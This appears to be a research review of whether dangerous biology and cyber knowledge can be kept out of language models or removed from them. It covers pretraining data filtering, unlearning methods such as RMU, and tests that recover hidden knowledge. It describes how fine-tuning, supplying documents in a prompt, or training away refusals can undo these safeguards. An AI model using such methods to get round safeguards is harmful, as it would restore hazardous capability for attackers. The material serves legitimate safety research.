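A model trained on filtered data never acquires the hazardous knowledge unless the filter misses something, whereas unlearning may leave that knowledge in a model that seems to lack it. Filtering experiments are expensive because each comparison requires training at least two models from scratch, so most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the commercial ones.

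### A filter for dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such twins with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to filter out the knowledge tested by the biology part of WMDP. According to a summary by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the study, the filter had to search more than 400 million documents.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers, which WMDP's makers had selected as close to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a smaller model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, classified the rest by whether they really dealt with the target topic. The filter needed this stage because words such as "pathogen" also appear in harmless articles about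 food or farming. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Each model trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. The researchers tried a strong and a weak filter, which differed only in the second phase.

| Filter | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Removes every suspect document (8.42% of all documents) | Removes every suspect document (9.36%) |
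| Weak | Same as the strong filter (8.42%) | Removes only suspect documents that the classifier rejects (4.96%) |

In the second phase, the classifier cleared almost half of the suspect documents, so the strong filter removed a lot of text that even a cautious classifier classified as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to miss as little of the target text as possible. During training, the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their smaller datasets, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

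WMDP's original questions were a poor measure of the effect of filtering. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing the options together, so the model cannot rule out implausible ones by comparing them.

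The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible options, and much worse than the unfiltered model on the stricter multiple-choice version. But they were not notably worse at common sense, reading comprehension or 53 academic subjects outside biology. Filtering had at most a minor effect on high-school and college biology.

This is strong evidence against one form of the thinness claim. The filtered models had roughly the same general skills as their twin, but those skills barely helped them on the stricter test. The close correlation between WMDP scores and general ability can also be misleading, since a developer can apparently remove most of the score without changing general ability. The result fits what Epoch AI calls the contingent world, where models know these facts because they have read them.

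The experiment's use of WMDP limits that conclusion. The benchmark mostly asks for specific facts, so it tests almost entirely the small hazardous part of a dangerous capability. A model could fail it and still have nearly all the skills that a real project requires, such as planning experiments and interpreting their results.

O'Brien and colleagues also left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of benign knowledge because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP. The tests therefore did not cover the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous material. A filtered model that still does well on college biology questions may have lost much of what a vaccine researcher would want from it.

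### Supplying the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what the shared skills can do once a model is given the missing facts. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the threat-related papers. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when they could read the abstract along with the question, which showed that the filtered models could use the information they had lacked.

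That is weak evidence that most of the capability is general. The question writers were told to make the questions trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Finding an answer in a paragraph takes much less skill than using the paragraph to plan an experiment, which the study did not test.

In 2025 the researchers did not consider this a serious weakness. They noted that anyone who can give a model dangerous documents through a search tool could also read them without a model. O'Brien (2026) now thinks he relied too much on what chatbots were like at the time. He writes that he knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that automate his experiments. If he is right, a capable agent with a few dangerous papers could be far more useful than the papers alone, and filtering the training data would not prevent that.

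O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on the threat-related papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took two passes through the set. The models' scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining had mostly failed within a few hundred steps.

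Measured by the training needed to relearn it, the missing part was substantial. But the filter had removed far more text than the attackers put back. If suspect documents were of average length, it removed about 42 billion tokens in the first phase alone, and the attackers' 305 million tokens are less than 1% of that. The fine-tuned models may still have lacked much of the ordinary virology that makes specialist papers easier to learn from. A narrower filter would have left that background in place, and relearning might then have been much faster.

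The amount of training was also small in absolute terms, at about 17 hours on two processors per run. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to do that could easily train for longer. They expect good documents to be harder to get than computing time. Even WMDP's fairly harmless datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

O'Brien has since become more pessimistic about filtering. He writes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can still fine-tune them or supply the filtered information in a prompt. He also worries that the 2025 paper made filtering look too good. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable.

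### How much harmless knowledge goes too

Part of the damage from filtering comes from training on less biology text. When O'Brien and colleagues used the weak filter, they replaced the removed documents with suspect ones that the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same. O'Brien later said that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the loss in benign knowledge.

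This matters for the thinness claim as well as for developers. Adding more general biology text mostly made up for removing the hazardous documents, so a model's skill at harmless biology seems to depend more on the amount of biology in its training data than on those particular documents. This would be expected if the hazardous part adds little to ordinary biology. Hazardous work could still depend heavily on ordinary biology.

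A narrower filter harms the model less but also removes less of the hazard. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also more ordinary science. They trained pairs of models with various thresholds, and replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of documents.

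When the filter removed too much text, the model's chemistry and biology skills declined most. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, no harmless skill declined significantly, and accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 percentage points above chance, which they report as a 33% reduction.

Two thirds of the gain over chance therefore remained after filtering. This could come from shared knowledge, which would support the claim that the hazardous part is small. But the filter may also have missed relevant text, or the models may have been guessing from the answer options, since the study used WMDP without the stricter selection of questions. The models also had little knowledge for a filter to remove, as the unfiltered one scored well below the 46% that always picking the longest answer scores on the biology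 questions.

Chen and colleagues had trouble defining the hazard for the filter. Of the classifiers they tested on artificial documents, the most accurate was a large language model given written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter that works on whole documents also has to keep or discard a document's hazardous and harmless passages together.

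### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid that choice by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to test dangerous skills meaningfully, they used medicine in place of the hazard and biology as the adjacent benign domain.

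To find the medical tokens, the researchers searched a larger model's internal activity for patterns that respond to medical content and used these to label a sample of text. They then trained a small classifier on the sample and ran it over the whole collection. The classifier uses context, so it can tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. In one version of the filter, the model still reads the medical tokens but never trains on predicting them. The other version replaces them with a placeholder.

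Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of the training text for models with 521 million parameters. Removing individual tokens damaged biology prediction less than removing whole documents did, for the same damage to medical prediction. Some of the collateral loss from ordinary filtering therefore comes from its imprecision rather than from any deep connection between medicine and biology.

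The largest filtered models scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A language model rated the filtered models' answers to open-ended health questions from the public far lower than the unfiltered model's, with correctness scores lower by a factor of ten or more. The filtered models' answers contained medical words but almost never used them properly. Scores in biology fell slightly, while those in other subjects did not.

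Rathi and Radford express what the model loses as a slowdown, the inverse of a compute ratio. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30, and hiding tokens caused one of more than 7,000. The difference in training loss is much smaller. If medical text followed the Chinchilla formula, a slowdown of 30 would correspond to a reducible loss about 1.7 times as high, and a slowdown of 7,000 to one nearly 4 times as high.

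The larger figure is also less certain. The researchers say their models span about a hundredfold range in compute, so a factor of 7,000 presumably depends on extending the curve for unfiltered models beyond that range. The ranking of the two filters does not depend on the exact number.

Medicine overlaps heavily with biology, so the small loss in biology shows that careful filtering can separate closely related fields. The experiment is weaker evidence for or against the claim that the hazardous part of a dangerous capability is small. Medicine is an entire profession with an enormous literature, so nobody would expect a model to pass medical exams on general skill alone. Its failure reveals little about a hazard that might consist of a few facts on top of ordinary virology.

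### Whether a model can infer what is missing

A capable model might be able to work out the facts that a filter removes, since people originally discovered all of them by starting from more general knowledge. The remaining text may also contain hints, for example in news reports, historical accounts and papers on related organisms.

A model can learn from small amounts of text that slip through a filter. Rathi and Radford recall GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, some of which contained short passages in French. Users could get it to produce basic French. GPT-2 learned this from the leftover passages rather than by inference, but the two look the same from outside, since in both cases the model has knowledge that its developer thought was gone.

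In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models can infer facts that are not stated in their training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then name the city as Paris, although no training example identified it and the model did not reason in writing before answering. The researchers were concerned, as we are here, that a model might piece together censored knowledge from scattered hints. They also found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated hidden structures.

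As the example shows, a model is likely to recover facts that are already implicit in its training data, as a city's position is in a few distances. The outcome of an experiment on a virus is usually not implicit in general biology, which is why somebody had to run the experiment. Inference is therefore likely to restore explanations and plans more easily than observations. Software is an exception, because an agent that has never read about a flaw can find it with little effort by trying inputs until the program crashes.

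The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues showed no sign of having inferred the missing biology, since they scored at chance when they could not see the answer options. But this was an easy test of the filter, because the models were small, had no training as assistants and answered without first working through the problem.

Filtering has so far looked more effective at larger scale. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as both grew, and Roland and colleagues found the same with their filtered models. The gap might have narrowed if larger models were better at inferring what the filter had removed. However, the filtered models still improved at medical text as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A filtered model could therefore become more dangerous in absolute terms while falling further behind an unfiltered model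 of the same size, and a developer worried about misuse should care more about the absolute level.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until they caught up with the unfiltered ones. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. Some of what they had learned elsewhere apparently made medicine easier to learn, as the thinness claim would predict.

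In another test, a simple classifier used each model's internal activity to tell medical tokens from others. It did this almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but it did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models had enough information to distinguish medicine from other subjects, but the biology in their training data had not been enough for them to learn its separate fields. Because these models had under two billion parameters, this is only modest evidence against the idea that models can infer filtered material from the text that remains.

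### Comparisons among reasoning models

The risk that a model will infer the missing material is a greater concern with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two developers have released comparisons with such models, and both found that removing text had small effects. However, neither compared two models that differed only in whether the text had been removed.

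O'Brien has written that the positive results on filtering are hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI. He probably means a comparison in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model, it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several collections of biological text. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. Because the two models did about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics, the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology once both had been trained in the same way to stop refusing requests. It did not, and they concluded that reducing the biology data had no substantial effect.

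This comparison is weak evidence that a model can do without the text. Scientific papers repeat one another a good deal, so half a collection can still contain much of the information in the whole. In the Chinchilla formula, even halving all the training data raises the part of the loss that depends on data by only about a fifth. The two models also differed in other ways, so some other advantage of gpt-oss could have hidden any harm to its performance in biology. The comparison shows that thinning out a subject has little effect, which is compatible with the large effects O'Brien and colleagues got by removing it.

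Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyber-related material while training Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives the company's own October 2026 results on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

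The reduced model kept about nine tenths of the score, which is roughly what we would expect for hacking if the thinness claim is right. It also did better than the previous Kimi model, so general progress had outweighed the removal, much as it did between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But the reduced model missed twice as much of the score as the full model, 19.0% compared with 9.5%, and that difference would grow in an attack that requires several such tasks in a row. If the scores were success rates and the tasks were independent, the full model would complete five in a row about 61% of the time and the reduced model about 35%.

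The removal may also have been far from complete. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from *mid-training*, which follows the bulk of pretraining, and from the later reinforcement learning tasks. If the earlier web text was left unchanged, the model had already been trained on a great deal of text about security. Its score would then reflect that training as well as general programming skill, and the comparison would mostly measure the value of additional security training in the two later stages.

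Neither case therefore shows whether the model inferred the missing knowledge or learned it from hazardous text that the filtering missed. To find out, a developer would have to train two large reasoning models that were identical except that one saw none of the hazardous text, and give both plenty of time to think but no web access. If the filtered model caught up with the other when it had longer to reason, inference would be the likely cause.

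### Rare facts and common skills

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works best on knowledge that few documents contain and that a model cannot easily derive. This would explain why filtering worked for biology when attempts to filter out toxic language had given mixed results. In some of those experiments, models that had seen less toxic text were even worse at resisting requests for it. A model can pick up the tendency to insult people from all kinds of text, without any precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact is precise and usually comes from a small set of documents. The hypothesis also fits the results with medicine.

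Programming skill that helps with attacks is harder to filter out. A filter could remove descriptions of particular exploits, but a model could still learn how software fails from bug reports and ordinary code. O'Brien thinks it is plausibly difficult to remove offensive cyber knowledge without harming software engineering, though he says he once thought the same about biology. The part a filter could remove is probably the specialised skill of turning crashes into exploits, at which Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5.

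Biology also involves skills that filtering would hardly affect. Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible at hazardous biology by giving it expert data and training it to use a web browser. The model became very good at written questions about biology, but it still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after practice on protocols with deliberate errors. Harmless research teaches this kind of troubleshooting just as well as hazardous research does. As models improve at it, filtering out dangerous facts will remove a smaller share of the help an attacker needs from them.

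Facts that are good candidates for filtering can also have legitimate uses. Anthropic has called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A vaccine laboratory would get the same model as an anonymous user, and would have to supply the missing literature itself or use a second model trained on it.

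## What unlearning and relearning show about entanglement

Unlearning starts from a trained model that has the hazardous knowledge, so it tests more directly than data filtering whether the model stores that knowledge separately from harmless knowledge. Hazardous and benign skills are *entangled* if they depend on the same parameters.

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The *forget set* represents what the model should lose, and the *retain set* represents what it should keep. The simplest method reverses ordinary training on the forget set and continues it on the retain set, by changing the parameters so as to minimise

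−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The number α sets the relative weight of the two goals. A low α makes the model forget a lot, including things nobody wanted it to forget, while a high α leaves it almost unchanged.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, contrasts methods that change a model's parameters with methods that intervene only while the model is running. The runtime methods preserve general skills but may suppress the model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Methods that change parameters have a similar weakness, because their users usually take poor answers to test questions as proof that the knowledge is gone.

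### The WMDP questions and the RMU method

Much of the evidence on unlearning hazardous knowledge comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test and an unlearning method. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions about the knowledge involved. The test is a proxy, so its questions cover precursors to the hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team discarded any that an expert flagged as sensitive. The published test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

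The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes on to the next. It adjusts three layers to minimise

average of ‖h − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set

Here h is the model's activations at a chosen layer during unlearning, and h₀ is the original model's activations at that layer on the same text. The direction u is random but fixed, and c is a scaling factor. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value that later layers cannot use. The second term keeps the activations on other text as they were.

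For biology, the forget set consisted of the scientific papers on which the test questions were based. For cybersecurity, it consisted of passages about offensive techniques from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set was encyclopedia text. The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

The table shows the accuracy of three open models, in per cent, before and after unlearning with RMU. Random guessing scores 25% on both WMDP and MMLU, the general knowledge test.

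| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These figures appear to support the idea that hazardous knowledge can be separated from general knowledge, since scores on hazardous topics fell almost to chance while general knowledge scores fell by two points at most. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that lowered the biology score most, to 43.8%, also lowered the MMLU score by about seven points.

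### Damage to virology and computer security

The overall MMLU score hides most of the damage. The researchers report that RMU greatly reduced accuracy in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazards. They give exact scores by subject for an earlier version of the method, called CUT:

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
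| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |

Both models ended up near chance in virology. Virology accounts for only 166 of about 14,000 MMLU questions, so Zephyr-7B's 29.5-point drop in the subject lowers its overall score by about a third of a point. A developer who checked only the overall score would conclude that unlearning had done almost no damage, even though a vaccine researcher would find the model useless.

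The training data did not require RMU to separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology, so the result may not mean that the two are inseparable. The forget set consisted of virology papers, most of whose content is presumably harmless, and the retain set contained little virology to protect. The researchers acknowledge that the encyclopedia text in the retain set was not enough to specify exactly what RMU should keep. They had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but found that the method worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because the model relearned the hazardous knowledge from similar text.

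Their experiments with harmless subjects also suggest that the method is imprecise. When they used CUT to unlearn law on Zephyr-7B, accuracy in law fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but accuracy in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning economics lowered accuracy in econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Unlearning physics hardly affected mathematics, which fell from 34.6% to 33.5%, although physics depends on mathematics at least as much as law depends on jurisprudence. The mathematics score had little room to fall, and the researchers had removed most equations from the physics texts. Still, the damage seems to have depended more on how similar the texts were than on how much one skill relied on another.

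The forget set may also fit the test poorly. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long keyword from each correct answer appeared in the corresponding forget set. It found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidental. RMU still brought cybersecurity scores close to chance, so it must have suppressed much that was not in its forget set, probably by disrupting the model's processing of anything that looked like security text.

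After the models unlearned biology and cybersecurity with CUT, accuracy on WMDP chemistry fell only from 44.2% to 40.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 54.4% to 50.2% on Yi-34B. This hints that the three hazards don't have a large component in common, since chemistry accuracy should otherwise have fallen more.

### Protecting the benign side

If the damage comes from an imprecise method, a more precise one should do less. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* tries to design such a method. The paper assumes that hazardous and benign questions produce similar activations. It attributes this similarity to how the questions were written, but does not measure it.

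The method runs 2,076 benign questions through the model, each chosen as the counterpart of a hazardous one, and finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the activations. It then allows only parameter changes that have no effect along those directions. If the columns of V are the protected directions, every change ΔW to a layer becomes ΔW(I − VVᵀ). An activation h in the span of the protected directions satisfies (I − VVᵀ)h = 0, so the layer's output for h doesn't change.

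The method could have failed if benign questions had used every available direction. In the layers it changes, the directions accounting for 95% of the variation across benign questions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. That leaves plenty of room for changes, but it doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge is in the remaining 92%.

The paper tests four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy before and after the main version of the method, which trains the model to do badly on hazardous cybersecurity text while changing it only within the permitted directions.

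| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

The method removed almost no knowledge from three models. Granite lost about 77% of its above-chance accuracy on cybersecurity questions, but also 73% on general ones, so the removal was barely selective. A second version of the method, which edits the parameters in one step, had the same trade-off. Protecting more of the benign directions preserved more general knowledge but removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

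The models' willingness to answer did change. Qwen answered 3.9% of hazardous questions, down from 22.5%, and still answered every benign one. But the benign measure records only whether the model answers, not how good the answer is. For example, Granite answered 99.8% of benign questions even after losing most of its general knowledge.

The joint decline on Granite may have causes other than entanglement. The protected directions came from benign dual-use questions, so nothing protected the history, law and other subjects in MMLU. The method also changed only one type of component in the last quarter of the layers, and the facts may be stored elsewhere. A third possible cause is that the hazardous text came from the same cybersecurity forget set that *SHRED* found to match fewer than half of the test questions. The paper reporting the Granite result does not compare its method with RMU,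 so it does not show whether protecting the benign directions was an improvement.

### Forgetting a concept only in harmful contexts

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, redefined successful forgetting as making a model unhelpful on harmful questions about a concept while leaving it useful on benign questions about the same concept. They collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign questions with answers. Each pair shares one of 68 concepts, such as social engineering or encryption.

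Kale and Harris first trained three Qwen-2.5 models (with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B on both halves, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. They also trained reference versions of two of the models on the benign half alone. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and helpfulness, and the difference between the two averages is the *contextual separation*. The scores below are for Llama.

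| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent (reversed training) | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers along with most of the useful ones. RMU did best of the four methods on this model and on two of the others, but its separation was only half that of the version that never trained on the harmful half. The ratio was about the same on the smallest Qwen model, with 0.26 for RMU against 0.56 for the version without the harmful training.

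The reference version, which was not trained on the harmful answers, was more helpful on benign questions than the version trained on everything (0.67 against 0.59), so the benign skill did not need those answers. Any usefulness that unlearning destroyed was therefore separable from them in principle, and the loss came from trying to undo the training afterwards.

This applies to fairly mild hazards. Kale and Harris excluded subjects such as bioterrorism, and their harmful answers came from GPT-3.5, an old model with limited expertise. The original models were presumably trained on web text about fraud and hacking, so the reference version would still have had some harmful knowledge even though it lacked the benchmark's harmful answers. GPT-5 wrote the benign answers, and differences in style may have made the two halves easier to tell apart.

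Kale and Harris also found that which concepts were easy to separate depended heavily on the model. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods on Llama. The rankings should be similar if the difficulty came from the concept itself, so entanglement seems to be at least partly a property of the network, as the parity puzzles of Michaud and colleagues also suggested.

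### Marking the knowledge instead of erasing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that erasure is the wrong goal, because a model refuses more precisely when it retains the hazardous knowledge. Their method, Token Inoculation, places a marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining. The model then learns to answer a hazardous question when the marker is present and refuse it otherwise. The company running the model never gives the public the marker.

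On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because the model refuses most of the questions. Average accuracy on the benign subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered WMDP biology accuracy to 1.9%, but it also lowered the benign average to 47.9%.

The researchers also asked the questions without answer options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each version, from a single run.

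| Version | Hazardous biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7 | 34.3 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 24.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 29.5 |

RMU kept 72% of the correct virology answers in this test, whereas its 2024 predecessor left virology at chance. The models and question formats differ, but Lee and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by how well they preserved virology. Choosing settings this way may avoid much of the damage, which would be odd if hazardous and ordinary virology were inseparable.

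RMU's wrong answers were not always harmless. Three language models judged the responses to the hazardous questions, and at least one of them flagged actionable detail in 13.8% of RMU's responses, compared with 45.0% of the original model's and 6.9% of Token Inoculation's.

Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by varying the share of correct hazardous answers in the marked training data from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing virology, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This suggests that a model can distinguish hazardous questions from ordinary virology, and that its hazardous knowledge helps it do so. But a model could do this without storing the two kinds of knowledge separately. The hazardous knowledge is still in the parameters, so the method offers no protection if someone obtains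 them, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Their work also shows that the size of the hazardous part depends on how it is defined. Even in papers that WMDP's makers had chosen as close to biological threats, the share of sentences counted as hazardous varied from 25% to 86% with the threshold the researchers set on a keyword-based score. They settled on 40.5% because it worked best on multiple-choice questions.

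### Two readings of quick relearning

Unlearned models often regain their scores after very little further training. Unlearning may have only hidden the knowledge, which would be a fault of the method. Or it may have removed a hazardous part so small that the model could quickly rebuild it from shared skills. That would strongly support the claim that this part is small, and it would make erasure nearly pointless.

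The WMDP paper reports this in its own tests. After cybersecurity knowledge was unlearned from a 7-billion-parameter model, further training restored its score. The paper is inconsistent about which text was used for that training. The main description names the retain corpus, which covers ordinary subjects such as databases and operating systems, but the graph's caption names the forget set. If the description is right, the model recovered without seeing any hazardous text, which would fit either reading.

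Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can rule out the second reading for facts. They retrained the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then measured its accuracy on other facts that could not be guessed from the first group. A model that had lost the second group should have gained almost no accuracy on it, but for knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. General skill cannot reconstruct an arbitrary fact, so the information must still have been in the parameters.

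The activations also support the first reading. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, removing the disturbance that RMU adds to them restores a significant part of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it.

Deeb and Roger also warn that tests on knowledge added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. *ConceptGuard* tests knowledge added by fine-tuning, so its unlearning scores could be too favourable.

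Later claims of resistance to relearning need some care. In the orthogonal unlearning experiments, a version of Qwen unlearned without protected directions regained half of its lost cybersecurity accuracy within 30 training steps, whereas the protected versions had regained none after 100. But the main protected version had lost only 1.2 percentage points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions, so it had hardly anything to relearn.

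Deeb and Roger's design works for facts that do not follow from one another, but many hazardous skills can be partly inferred from other skills. For example, a model that can debug programs might work out a good deal about exploiting them. For such skills, the best control is a model that never saw the hazardous text. Researchers would give it the same further training as the unlearned model and compare how fast the two improve.

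| Unlearned model | Model that never saw the text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers quickly | Learns slowly | Unlearning hid the knowledge |
| Recovers quickly | Learns quickly | The residue is thin, and shared skills rebuild it |
| Recovers slowly | Learns slowly | Unlearning removed a substantial residue |
| Recovers slowly | Learns quickly | Unlearning damaged the model's ability to learn the subject |

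The second row does not prove that the unlearning worked, because hidden knowledge and a thin residue could both be present. The control also has to be similar to the unlearned model in every other way. If a broad filter removed background knowledge from the control and so slowed its learning, researchers may wrongly conclude that the unlearned model retained hidden knowledge.

The filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest to this comparison. Its filtered models resisted relearning for far longer than most models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. For factual biology, this suggests that models relearn quickly after such safeguards because the knowledge was only hidden, rather than because the hazardous part is small. The filter was broad enough to leave some doubt, however, and the result may not apply to writing exploits, where experiments are quick.

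The reference model in *ConceptGuard* is a control of the same kind, but Kale and Harris used it to measure separation and did not retrain it on the harmful answers. It therefore cannot show how quickly a model without those answers would catch up.

### What collateral damage can prove

Successful unlearning would tell us more about entanglement than failed unlearning does. If a method removed a hazardous skill, left knowledge of virology intact, and produced a model that resisted retraining as well as one that had never seen the hazardous text, it would prove that the skill was separable in that network. Damage to virology proves only that one method, with one forget set and one retain set, failed to separate them. Failures by many different methods would be better evidence of entanglement, but existing methods often use the same forget sets and the same test, so they may fail for the same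 reasons.

The damage from unlearning is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of never training on the hazardous text. Suppose that unlearning lowers a model's virology score by 30 points, and that training an otherwise identical model without the hazardous text lowers it by 5. At most 5 points of the loss would then be due to virology skill depending on that text, and the unlearning method would have caused the other 25. The study by O'Brien and colleagues cannot provide the figure for training without the text, since its tests of benign knowledge left out virology.

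Leaving out a document also leaves out whatever ordinary virology it contains, so even a loss of 5 points would not show that the two kinds of knowledge occupy the same parameters.

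## Whether ordinary training would separate the hazardous part by itself

If ordinary training already put hazardous knowledge in its own part of a network, a developer could switch that part off without filtering the training text or making the network unlearn anything. Networks sometimes develop *functional specialization*, in which different parts come to serve different tasks, without being designed to. Experiments on small networks suggest that this is more likely when the tasks need different computations, their inputs are mostly unrelated, and the network has too few neurons or connections for every part to handle every task.

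### A network with two modules

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied these conditions in a network small enough to control completely. It had two modules, each a densely connected group of neurons, and the researchers chose how many connections ran between them. The network received images of two handwritten digits. The right answer was one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The tidy solution is for each module to recognise one digit and pass on a single bit indicating whether it is odd.

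The networks seldom settled on this solution, even when each module received only its own digit. Specialization was still weak when about 11% of the possible connections between the modules were in place, although a network that sparse scores 0.4 out of a maximum of 0.5 on a standard measure of structural modularity, which counts as very modular. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) had used larger modules, and two of its three measures of specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections existed.

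The researchers then varied the inputs and the network. The modules did not specialize when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one digit revealed a lot about the other. They specialized more when the two inputs came from different sets of letters. Smaller modules and fewer connections also increased specialization. When both modules received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mainly on module size. In that case, a module specialized only when it was too small to recognise both digits.

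Ordinary training does not always make a network separate independent inputs. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes networks that had to track two independent streams of information. Their neurons responded to mixtures of the two streams unless training penalized the information shared between two groups of neurons.

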